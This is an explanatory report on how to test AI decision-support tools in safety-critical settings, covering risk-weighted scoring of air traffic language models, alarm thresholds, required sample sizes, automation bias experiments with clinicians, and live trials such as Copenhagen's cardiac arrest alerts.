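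A utility score adds points for early detection and subtracts points for late, premature and false alarms. In the 2019 research competition that popularised it, a model that never raised an alarm scored 0. In an external test, the median utility score was below 0, worse than using no model, although the median AUROC was a respectable 0.783. The two medians may come from different sets of models, and the utility result depends on the penalties the competition's designers chose for each kind of error.

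### Weighting errors by their consequences

Sensitivity counts every miss equally, whether the tool overlooks a gas leak or a slow drip. Two studies of air traffic control tried to weight errors by the harm they could do. Both tested language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, on radio messages between controllers and pilots.

Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, used 1,000 messages from ground control at Singapore's Changi Airport. Each model had to identify the type of instruction and the details in it. Five controllers from Beijing rated how dangerous it would be to lose each detail. The callsign, which identifies the aircraft, got a weight of 1.00, the runway 0.95, the radio frequency 0.30 and a greeting 0.05. The score for a message is

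score = r × (Σ w × m) / (Σ w),

where w is the weight of each critical detail and m is 1 if the model got it right and 0 if it did not. The factor r is 1 if the model identified the type of instruction. If it did not, r is 0 for high-risk instructions, 0.4 for medium-risk ones and 0.8 for low-risk ones.

Suppose a controller tells an aircraft to give way to a vehicle. The critical details are the callsign, with a weight of 1.00, and the vehicle, with a weight of 0.65. A model that gets everything right except the vehicle scores 1.00/1.65, or 0.61. A model that classifies the message as a greeting scores 0, even if it identifies the callsign and vehicle correctly, because giving way is a high-risk instruction.

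| Model | Average over details, unweighted | Weighted by risk | Instruction and every critical detail right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.25 |

The penalty for mistaking the type of instruction lowered GPT-5.1's score from 0.88 to 0.68. The weights on the details, already included in the 0.88, did not lower it. The strict measure in the last column, the share of messages in which a model got everything critical right, separates the three models best. It was 42% for GPT-5.1 and about a quarter for the Gemini models, although the three are practically tied on the risk-weighted score.

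The models worked from clean written transcripts, which a control tower does not have. When the text came from speech recognition software instead, the risk-weighted score of GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, fell from 0.45 to 0.07.

A weighted average also lets a model make up for a dangerous error by getting several minor details right. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, therefore used a score that multiplies instead of adding, with weights based on ratings from 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India:

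score = exp( Σ w × ln(ε + m) / Σ w ), with ε = 0.00001.

Since m is always 0 or 1, this comes to almost exactly 10<sup>−5s</sup>, where s is the share of the total weight that the model missed. In one example, a model mistakes flight level 240 for 250. The altitude carries 32% of the weight, so the weighted average is still 0.68, while the new score is 0.02.

The researchers chose the constant ε, which affects how harsh the score is. With ε at 0.01, the same altitude error would score about 0.23. They report that varying ε did not change the main rankings of models, so the score is more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether one is safe enough. The score also correlated better with controllers' ratings of 200 outputs than the conventional measure did (0.68 against 0.44).

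On 500 American and European messages, GPT-5.4 scored 0.74 on the conventional measure and 0.54 on the new one. It got 44% of the messages completely right, compared with 36% for GPT-5.1. Neither study includes the newer models released since, which may well do better. Better instructions made more difference than the newer GPT model did. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 41% to 61% of messages completely right after the researchers gave it air traffic rules and worked examples.

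Chang, Pham and colleagues also asked models to judge how dangerous it was when a pilot repeated an instruction incorrectly. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-Plus had nearly identical scores for understanding instructions, but GPT-4o-mini rated the danger too low in 46% of cases, compared with 5% for Qwen-Plus. Control room staff who tested only whether their tool could extract the facts from a report would not notice such a difference.

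### Calibration and the cost of errors

Choosing a threshold is easier if the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often reports turn out to be urgent. Of the reports a calibrated model scores at 20%, about 20 in 100 are urgent. Testers can check this by sorting old reports into bands by score and counting the urgent ones in each.

The AUROC does not measure calibration. Halving every score would make the probabilities wrong but leave the ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged. Epic's second version ranks patients fairly well, but Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. They rescaled its scores to run from 0 to 1 and found an average gap of 0.05, or five percentage points, between predicted and actual risk. That gap is larger than the overall rate of sepsis, which was 2.9% of visits.

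With a calibrated score, the threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that a report is urgent, M the cost of missing an urgent report and F the cost of a false alarm. Leaving the report unflagged has an expected cost of p × M, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. The tool should flag the report when the first is larger, which means when

p > F / (F + M).

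If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the tool should flag any report with a probability above 1/51, or about 2%, of being urgent. With a threshold of 50%, so that "urgent" means "more likely than not", the tool would miss far too many urgent reports.

Managers can make the same choice without calibrated scores if they have the counts from a test. The table applies three possible costs to the thresholds from the earlier example and gives the results per 10,000 reports. One unit is the cost of one false alarm.

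| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | If it costs 50 | If it costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 99 | **399** | 1,599 | 6,099 |
| Middle | 10 | 495 | 595 | **995** | 2,495 |
| Low | 3 | 1,485 | 1,515 | 1,635 | **2,085** |

The middle threshold does the least total harm if one miss is as bad as between about 20 and 141 false alarms. Managers who cannot agree on an exact figure may still agree that it falls in that range. The figure is worth writing down because someone would have to defend it to the people who live next to the gas pipe.

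The calculation gives every false alarm the same weight, but one on a quiet afternoon wastes five minutes, while one during a storm also delays everything queued behind it. Some misses are also more serious than others, so a control room might set a lower threshold for reports that mention gas. The counts apply only to sites with a similar mix of reports.

### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose the supplier says that its tool misses fewer than 1% of urgent reports, and a test on 50 urgent reports finds no misses. The test does not establish that claim, because a tool that missed 5% would still have about an 8% chance of missing none of the 50 (0.95<sup>50</sup>).

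If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent urgent cases is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below p, testers need this chance to be no more than 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system misses none of n urgent cases, the test supports a miss rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Supporting a miss rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 urgent cases with no misses. In the control room, where ten reports arrive each hour and one in a hundred is urgent, collecting that many cases would take about 30,000 reports and 3,000 hours.

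| Claimed miss rate | Urgent reports needed, with no misses | Fault reports needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 30 | 3,000 | 12.5 days |
| Under 1% | 300 | 30,000 | About 4 months |
| Under 0.1% | 3,000 | 300,000 | Nearly 3.5 years |

If the system misses one urgent report, supporting the 1% claim takes about 470 urgent reports instead of 300. By the same arithmetic, showing that an aircraft system fails dangerously less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure, so nobody can prove it by testing alone.

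The earlier example had 10 misses in 100 urgent reports. That result is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Over a year with 876 urgent reports, that would mean roughly 44 to 158 misses.

Testers could save time by searching several years of archives for urgent reports only, provided somebody established what every report turned out to be. If the archive marks as urgent only the faults that crews noticed at the time, the search will miss the less obvious ones, and the tool will look better than it is.

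The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future work. Three hundred reports from one storm, half of them about the same broken main, contain much less information than reports of 300 separate faults. Supporting the same claim for gas leaks alone takes 300 gas-leak cases. If 1% of the labels are wrong, no number of cases can establish a miss rate under 0.1%.

Adding more cases does not correct a bad label. The Michigan team had 2,552 sepsis cases, enough to put the AUROC between 0.62 and 0.64 with 95% confidence. Epic had developed and tested its model on 405,000 patient visits. The Michigan team and Epic disagreed mainly about what to count as sepsis and when it began.

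### Outcomes that depend on what people did

The outcomes in old records depend partly on how staff responded at the time. A prompt repair can make a correct warning look like a false alarm, and it can also hide a miss. For example, an operator may have reported a hot pump and stopped it before it broke down. If testers label reports by whether the machine failed, they will mark a tool correct for putting that report at the bottom of the queue, even though the pump needed attention.

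Recommendations are even harder to score. If the tool recommends closing a valve but the crew in the recorded case replaced a seal instead, the log contains only the result of replacing the seal. Engineers have to estimate what closing the valve would have done, either by simulating it or by asking experienced colleagues.

Old cases also don't show what an operator would have done with the tool's advice. The test counts a flag as a catch if the score passes the threshold, even if a real operator would have dismissed it after a run of false alarms. For example, the model flagged the 183 patients in Michigan, who had not received prompt treatment, but the records cannot show how many a doctor would have treated sooner after seeing the alert.

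## Experiments with operators

Testers check whether operators would catch the urgent reports that the fault-report tool misses. They give the operators a set of cases, vary the tool's output and record what the operators decide.

### Following, missing and ignoring

Automation bias can cause errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, for example by starting the dismantled standby pump because the tool suggested it. It can also cause errors of omission, in which people miss something that the system did not flag, such as a gas leak report that an operator leaves unopened because the tool marked it routine.

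Complacency means watching a system less closely because it has usually been right. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) warns that an aid that is right 95% of the time may cause its most serious failures after users learn that they usually don't need to check it. Control-room operators would learn this quickly, because 9,405 of the tool's 9,415 "routine" labels are right.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond slowly to alerts, or to ignore them, after receiving many that needed no action. About 85% of the tool's flags are false alarms, so an operator who dismisses a flag is usually right. A crew can experience alert fatigue with flagged reports and be complacent about unflagged ones during the same shift.

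Too much routine information can hide a warning even when no software is ranking the information. *Prioritizing Safety-Critical Information in the National Airspace System* (Sanders, 2026) describes a near miss at San Francisco in 2017. The crew of an Air Canada flight overlooked or misread a runway closure notice that was among many less important notices.

Experimenters measure over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that people follow, and under-reliance, the share of correct advice that they reject. *From Text to Trust* (2025) calculates both by comparing people's final decisions with the AI's. If operators accept six of ten wrong "routine" labels, their over-reliance is 60%. If they dismiss nine of 90 correct flags, their under-reliance is 10%.

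Someone can agree with wrong advice without being misled by it, because they may have reached the same answer alone. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) allows for this by recording each person's own decision first and counting only the cases where it differs from the AI's. If two of the ten reports would have looked routine to the operators anyway, the operators began with the right answer on eight and switched to the AI's wrong answer on four, an over-reliance rate of 50%.

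### Testing the claim that a person checks

The tool marks 10 of every 100 urgent reports as routine. Suppose that operators working without it recognise 80% of urgent reports. If they judge the ten mislabelled reports just as well, they catch eight and miss two. If they accept the "routine" label on 60% of the ten, they miss six.

| What operators do with the ten missed reports | Lost per 100 urgent reports | Lost per year |
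|---|---|---|
| Catch 80% independently | 2 | About 18 |
| Accept the "routine" label in 60% | 6 | About 53 |
| Never open them | 10 | About 88 |

Multiplying the two miss rates in a safety assessment (0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02) would assume the first row. If the second row were true, the result would understate the losses by a factor of three. Alert fatigue would add to the losses, since operators who also dismissed one in twenty of the 90 correct flags would lose another four or five urgent reports.

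To find out which row applies, testers could mix urgent reports that the tool missed with ordinary ones and give them to two randomly chosen groups of operators. Only one group would see the tool's labels. If that group caught 40% of the urgent reports and the other caught 80%, the labels would account for the difference.

The group without labels might also catch only half. A vaguely worded report that misleads the tool may mislead people too, and then the two miss rates are not independent even if nobody trusts the tool too much. Testers would need many operators, since a few very trusting ones could otherwise account for most of the misses.

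The experiment also has to resemble the job. Operators who receive each report on its own, with time to read it, may do well with reports that they would never reach in a sorted queue. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes researchers' argument that organisations should evaluate people and algorithms together, and observe how people respond when the technology performs well, moderately and badly. Testing operators only when the tool performs well would show little about over-reliance.

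### Doctors given wrong advice

Most of the recent controlled experiments are in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

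Newer trials use language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers randomly chose half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

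Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians averaged 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% when the recommendations for three cases were altered, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from those three cases, it averaged about 28 points on each.

Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial shows how much errors in its advice reduced the physicians' performance, but not whether they would have done better without it. The mammogram experiment has the same limitation. Some of the drop in performance could come from lacking good advice on a hard case rather than from being misled by bad advice.

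Jabbour and colleagues' randomised study of clinicians in 13 American states does have a baseline. Stein reports that accurate AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. If we use the smaller gain, average accuracy would break even when about 20% of the advice was wrong, because 0.8 × 2.9 and 0.2 × 11.3 are both about 2.3. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier work that put the break-even point at a similar level, with an aid possibly worse than none below a reliability of roughly 70% to 75%.

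These figures are rough and hard to apply to the fault-report tool, which classifies most reports correctly, although most of its flags are wrong.

### Why the reported rates differ so much

Published rates of automation bias range from under 1% to well over half, partly because researchers divide by different totals. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with a clinical cut-off at 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched to the AI's side of the cut-off 67 times. These switches corrected 29 errors and created 38, which the paper reports as an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). Stein gives a range of 6% to 11% for similar reversals in earlier clinical studies. The 560 assessments include those where the AI was right, so 7% is not the share of wrong advice that the experts followed.

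A randomised trial of a model for reading lung tissue, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's prediction in 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%), and improved more often than that. In 12 of the 32, the change met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Those 12 cases are 0.2% of all observations, but 10% of the 120 in which the model was wrong. The 0.2% figure is useful to a hospital that wants to know the total harm, and the 10% figure to one considering a less accurate model.

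Experience also affects how often AI misleads people, though not consistently. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI had wrongly marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were misled much more often. The aneurysm study had too few expert readers to safely conclude that AI errors don't mislead senior staff.

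### When the advice helped

People can follow some wrong advice from an AI system and still be more accurate overall than they would be alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a language model system that looks up medical texts and cites them. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

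When CORA was wrong and the doctor had started with the right answer, the doctor gave it up in 17 of 48 cases (35% over-reliance). When CORA was right and the doctor had started with a wrong answer, the doctor failed to adopt the correct one in 61 of 171 cases (36% under-reliance). The doctors could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they had as much room to improve at accepting correct advice as at rejecting wrong advice.

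Randomised trials without planted errors have given mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave one group of physicians access to GPT-4 and another only their usual resources. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, notes that GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, although it did well on the cases by itself. In a later trial on patient management, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. Stein reports that in a chest-pain scenario from *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, by Goh, Bunning and colleagues, accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another.

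In several of these trials, the physician and the AI together did no better than the AI alone. This weakens the assumption that adding a person to an accurate tool must make a control room safer. However, the written cases gave the physician and the AI the same information, whereas operators know things the tool doesn't, such as which pump has been taken apart.

### Testing the remedies

Designers often propose adding explanations to a system's output. In Jabbour's study, biased AI lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *From Text to Trust* added a language model's written analysis to an AI's recommendations and found no significant change in accuracy or reliance.

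Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, doctors abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when they thought no source did. The numbers are small, and the doctors judged the sources themselves, so the more convincing citations may have come with harder questions. The gap is still too large to ignore, especially since good citations also helped doctors accept correct advice.

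One kind of explanation did help in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), where people used an imperfect aid to avoid collisions in a simplified ship simulation. They followed the aid more and performed better when the instructions explained beforehand which features of the situation it used. In the control room, the equivalent might be to tell operators that the tool reads the text of a report but not the maintenance register.

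Pharmer and colleagues also showed people a confidence estimate with each recommendation, but this did not help. People already followed the aid less on difficult problems, where it was less reliable. *Engaging with AI* (2025), however, found that seeing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and reject it when it was wrong, whereas seeing its past performance probably made them rely on it more even when it was wrong.

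*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such signals in a larger medical study. In it, 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which again contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green light with an accuracy rating averaged from three other kinds of language model. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

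This trial provides the best evidence here for any remedy, but it may overestimate the benefit. Researchers inserted the mistakes into ChatGPT's advice, so other models had a good chance of spotting them. If all the models made the same mistake, the light could be green for a wrong answer. The physicians also received both kinds of information together, so the trial cannot show which one helped.

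Another proposal is to have people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which some physicians received the AI's opinion first and others second. Physicians did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources. CORA's users also recorded their own answers first, and still gave up a third of the correct answers that CORA contradicted. Nobody ran the same experiment without that step, so it may have reduced the number of correct answers they gave up.

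If operators must judge every report before seeing its label, they have to read all the reports, and a tool meant to sort the queue can no longer bring the urgent ones forward. Asking for the operator's judgment first makes more sense when the tool recommends actions. An operator could, for example, write down what to do about a pump before the tool suggests anything.

Forced review has had similar results. Chanda and colleagues required doctors to rate whether each source supported the answer. This made the doctors look at the evidence, but they still misjudged some of it. A second reviewer may not help much either. Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing irregularities that the automation had failed to flag. People who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both omission and commission, but merely having to follow a procedure did not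 have the same effect.

The trial with physicians in Pakistan shows that 20 hours of training does not remove the problem, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced the problem. Aviation research summarised by Stein suggests that trainees benefit more from experiencing deliberate failures of the automation than from hearing that failures are possible. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings reduced how much of an AI's bias people took on in three experiments with invented diseases and tissue samples.

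*Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from outcomes that contradict an AI's suggestions. The task was a single, simple choice between giving a treatment and withholding it. Control-room operators would have less feedback to learn from, since a crew's findings may arrive hours later or not at all.

### Cockpits and nuclear control rooms

Aviation researchers found automation bias long before chatbots. In cockpit simulations that Stein describes, pilots followed automated recommendations that contradicted their own assessments and the other instruments. Some had said beforehand that a false automated alert would not make them shut down an engine, but then shut one down in the simulator after such an alert. This is a good reason not to rely on operators' statements in interviews that they would overrule a bad recommendation.

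There is much less evidence about current AI in this work. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, July 2026) describes AI for cockpits and air traffic operations rooms as still at the research and development stage. For the FAA, Sanders has planned simulator studies in which certified controllers work through scenarios of varying traffic and complexity while researchers measure their performance, workload and trust. The March 2026 plan concerns how to prioritise safety information, which is close to what the fault-report tool does, but it contains no results yet.

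The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has acknowledged that much of the basis for its human factors guidance comes from other fields, such as aviation and defence, and only a limited amount from experiments in nuclear settings. It began using simulators to fill the gap.

*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a display that gives operators several possible diagnoses, the AI's confidence in each, the reasons, and the time left before the reactor shuts down automatically. The design is based on a careful analysis of how operators think. But the paper covers only the design, and the mixed results for explanations and confidence displays suggest that even a sensible design needs testing with crews.

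### AI agents on a controllers' training course

Researchers in Britain have put AI agents through part of the course that trains human air traffic controllers. NATS, which runs air traffic control there, gives its recruits a five-month basic course that follows the aviation regulator's requirements and includes about 30 practice exercises in a simulator. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, recreated the exercises in their own simulator and kept the three examination exercises hidden, as the training college does with its students.

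The experiment tested two agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for efficient flight paths. Each agent controlled air traffic in three half-hour exercises while an instructor watched and wrote a report. An assessor then graded the agents in four areas, and an agent had to be rated "satisfactory" in all four to pass.

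| Agent and test date | Areas passed | Areas failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Revised Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

The assessor's comments record no case in which either agent let aircraft come closer than the minimum distance, so a test that counted such cases would have given both a perfect score. But by the same rule of three as for missed reports, ninety minutes without a case is only enough evidence for a rate below about two an hour. The instructors based their safety grades on technique instead. Trainees learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. Hawk failed to do this six times and also gave one unsafe instruction.

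Expert graders can disagree, so Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently score 19 runs by trainees and agents. The instructors' agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. This is far better than chance, but some instructors may still have been stricter than others. The instructors scored the agents about as consistently as they scored the trainees.

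The experiment provides more evidence about the agents than about how controllers and AI work as a team. The human participants were examiners, and no controller had to decide whether to accept an agent's instruction. The experiment also excluded communication and human factors, two of the six areas in the human course. Researchers could test the team by showing working controllers one of Hawk's unsafe instructions as a suggestion, while the aircraft were still far apart, and counting how many accepted it.

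### Volunteers, planted errors and short sessions

Volunteers may check advice more carefully than they would on a night shift because they know they are being observed, or less carefully because nobody will get hurt. The written cases also leave out interruptions and the needs of other patients. *Stuck on Suggestions* added time pressure and found that experts were misled about as often, but by larger margins. Errors could therefore be more serious in real work than in the laboratory, even if they are no more frequent.

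Experimenters also make the AI err much more often than a useful tool would. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of 35 clinicians handling simulated emergencies, set its AI's accuracy at 75%. The researchers wanted enough wrong recommendations to measure over-reliance without causing participants to stop trusting the system.

| Experiment or tool | Share of advice that was wrong |
|---|---|
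| ChatGPT advice with planted errors, Pakistan | 50% |
| Mammogram ratings, after the first ten | 30% |
| Simulated emergencies | 25% |
| CORA, on questions that three doctors rated | 12.5% |
| Lung tissue model | 2.3% |
| The fault-report tool's "routine" labels | 0.1% |

Frequent errors in an experiment exaggerate the total harm, because a tool that is wrong half the time gives people far more bad advice than one that is rarely wrong. They may also make people seem more vigilant than they are, since people who have just caught a mistake are likely to check the next answer. After hundreds of consecutive correct labels, operators could over-rely on the tool's "routine" labels more than participants did in any of the experiments in the table.

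Testing this realistically would be slow. The tool misses about one urgent report in 1,000, so an operator would work roughly twelve eight-hour shifts before a missed one arrived. Researchers could shorten the wait by planting a single missed leak late in a long, uneventful session, but each operator would then provide only one measurement, so forty measurements would take forty operators.

Short sessions also cannot reproduce habits that form over weeks. Six written cases in 75 minutes won't cause alert fatigue, and any loss of skill would take months to appear. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) makes recommendations for experiments in which people encounter the same algorithm repeatedly. A control room could apply the idea by testing its crews in their first week with the tool and again after three months, using different reports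 of similar difficulty. Operators who caught eight of ten missed reports in the first test might catch only four in the second.

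## Trials in live operations

A live trial uses the control room's own reports, crews and night shifts, unlike an experiment with volunteers. Some trials measure only how the tool performs, while others can also show whether it improves the work.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, also called a "shadow trial" or "shadow evaluation" (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), the tool runs on live cases while its output stays hidden from the people doing the work. In the control room, the tool might score every report for three months while the crews work as before. Testers would then compare the scores with what the crews found at the machines.

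Trials on live data can reveal faults that tests on archived data miss. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman et al., 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants' swollen kidneys will need surgery. On images held back for testing, its AUROC was 0.90. When the team ran it silently on new patients from August to December 2020, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and at the chosen threshold it flagged all 523 kidneys.

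The new patients were younger than those in the training data, but adjusting for age barely improved the model's performance. The main cause was that the developers had trained the model on JPEG files, while the new images were PNG files. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85, and a retrained version scored above 0.9 in a second silent trial. Clinicians had not seen the faulty predictions, so the error did not affect any infant's treatment.

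A silent trial cannot test how people respond to the system's output, because nobody sees it. In live use, people might follow a wrong flag, ignore a correct one or stop reading unflagged reports. A silent trial also cannot test how much longer some reports wait when the system reorders the queue, because the order doesn't change during the trial.

Researchers also tend to use silent trials narrowly. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 trials from 2015 to 2025. Most measured AUROC, sensitivity and similar metrics. Far fewer checked the tool's output against what clinicians on site had established, and relatively few discussed how people would work with the tool.

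Hiding the output can be ethically awkward. A tester who sees that the tool has flagged a gas leak in a report the crew has not opened can hardly wait for the trial to end before speaking up. *Transforming sepsis management* raises a similar concern about hospitals, where silent AI complicates informed consent. One solution is to store the scores unread until each case is closed. People near the leak are then no worse off than they would be without the tool.

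### Comparing work with and without the tool

To measure the tool's effect on the work, evaluators have to show its output to the crew and compare the results with work done without it. A before-and-after comparison is the easiest method, but it can't separate the tool's effect from other changes. If urgent reports waited 25 minutes on average last winter and 12 minutes this winter, the tool may have saved 13 minutes, but the winter may also have been milder or the company may have hired another operator. Managers also tend to buy a tool after a bad spell, and many bad spells would have ended without the tool.

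Hospitals often make other changes when they introduce AI. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a British hospital trust where the time from chest X-ray to CT scan (a more detailed X-ray scan) fell from 6 days to 3.6 after the trust introduced AI. The trust had also redesigned much of the process around the scan, so the comparison cannot show how much the AI contributed.

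In a stepped introduction, a company starts the tool at one site after another, and the sites still waiting serve as a comparison. Suppose waits fall by 13 minutes in the first control room and by 8 minutes over the same months in a room that doesn't have the tool yet. The best estimate of the tool's effect is then 5 minutes. This comparison rules out causes that affect all the rooms equally, such as a mild winter, but not causes peculiar to one room. If the company lets the keenest manager go first, for example, the estimate may include the effect of good management. Choosing the order at random reduces that problem.

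The FAA's staged rollout of SMART, the air traffic planning tool, could have allowed such a comparison, because most en route centres worked without the tool for the first seven weeks.

Randomisation is the strongest design because chance alone decides which work gets the tool. With enough cases, the two groups will be similar even in ways nobody thought to measure. Testers can randomise by case, with the software assigning each report to a group at random. This suits a tool that advises on one case at a time, but the results can mislead when cases share a queue, because flagged reports from one group overtake reports from the other.

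The queue formulas show how large this error can be. With the poorer model that flags 40% of reports, full introduction would cut the mean wait for urgent reports from 25 minutes to about 7, a saving of 18 minutes. In a trial that used the tool on a random half of the reports, the other half would wait 30 minutes instead of 25, because flagged reports would go ahead of them. Urgent reports in the tool's half would wait about 6 minutes. The trial would therefore show a saving of 24 minutes, a third more than the room would get from full introduction.

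Randomising whole days or whole sites avoids most of this interference, but it takes more cases. Reports from the same room resemble each other, since they come from the same machines and crews. If each room contributes m reports and the correlation between outcomes in the same room is c, the number of reports must grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × c.

Suppose each of 20 rooms provides 1,000 reports, and the correlation between reports from the same room is only 0.01. The 20,000 reports would then contain only as much information as about 1,800 independent ones, a reduction by a factor of about 11.

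### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a model at Copenhagen's emergency medical service, which takes about 130,000 emergency calls a year. The model processed call audio and estimated every second how likely it was that the patient's heart had stopped. Whenever the model flagged a suspected arrest, the software randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. Dispatchers could not distinguish a call with a suppressed alert from one that the model had not flagged.

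The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The service received 226,130 calls, but the model processed only 169,049 of them because its server was too small. The researchers randomised 5,242 suspected cardiac arrests. Most were false alarms, and 654 confirmed arrests remained after other exclusions.

| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
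| Mean time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the model detected arrests better and faster than the dispatchers. Across all the calls it processed, its sensitivity was 85.0%, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers, and its alerts came about 20 seconds before the dispatchers recognised the arrest. Its sensitivity and specificity were almost the same as in an earlier test on recorded calls, but that test could not have shown that the alerts would have so little effect.

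Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers had not complied with the alerts, and wrote that the dispatchers should have been better trained. The dispatchers also had reason to doubt the alerts, since more than 80% were false. If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. This would have increased such dispatches by only 2.7%, which a city might well accept.

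The alerts also had little room to improve recognition in this trial. It counted only arrests that the model had detected, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these without an alert. Even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by at most 9.5 percentage points, but the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10. The published counts give a 95% interval from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, so a modest but valuable benefit remains possible. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, and the alerts may have taught them to notice signs of arrest in calls without one.

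Researchers at UC San Diego used de-identified 911 calls to test ChatCPR, an AI system that coaches people through chest compressions. Such a test can compare the quality of instructions but cannot show whether a frightened caller would follow them.

### Faster X-ray reports, but no faster diagnosis

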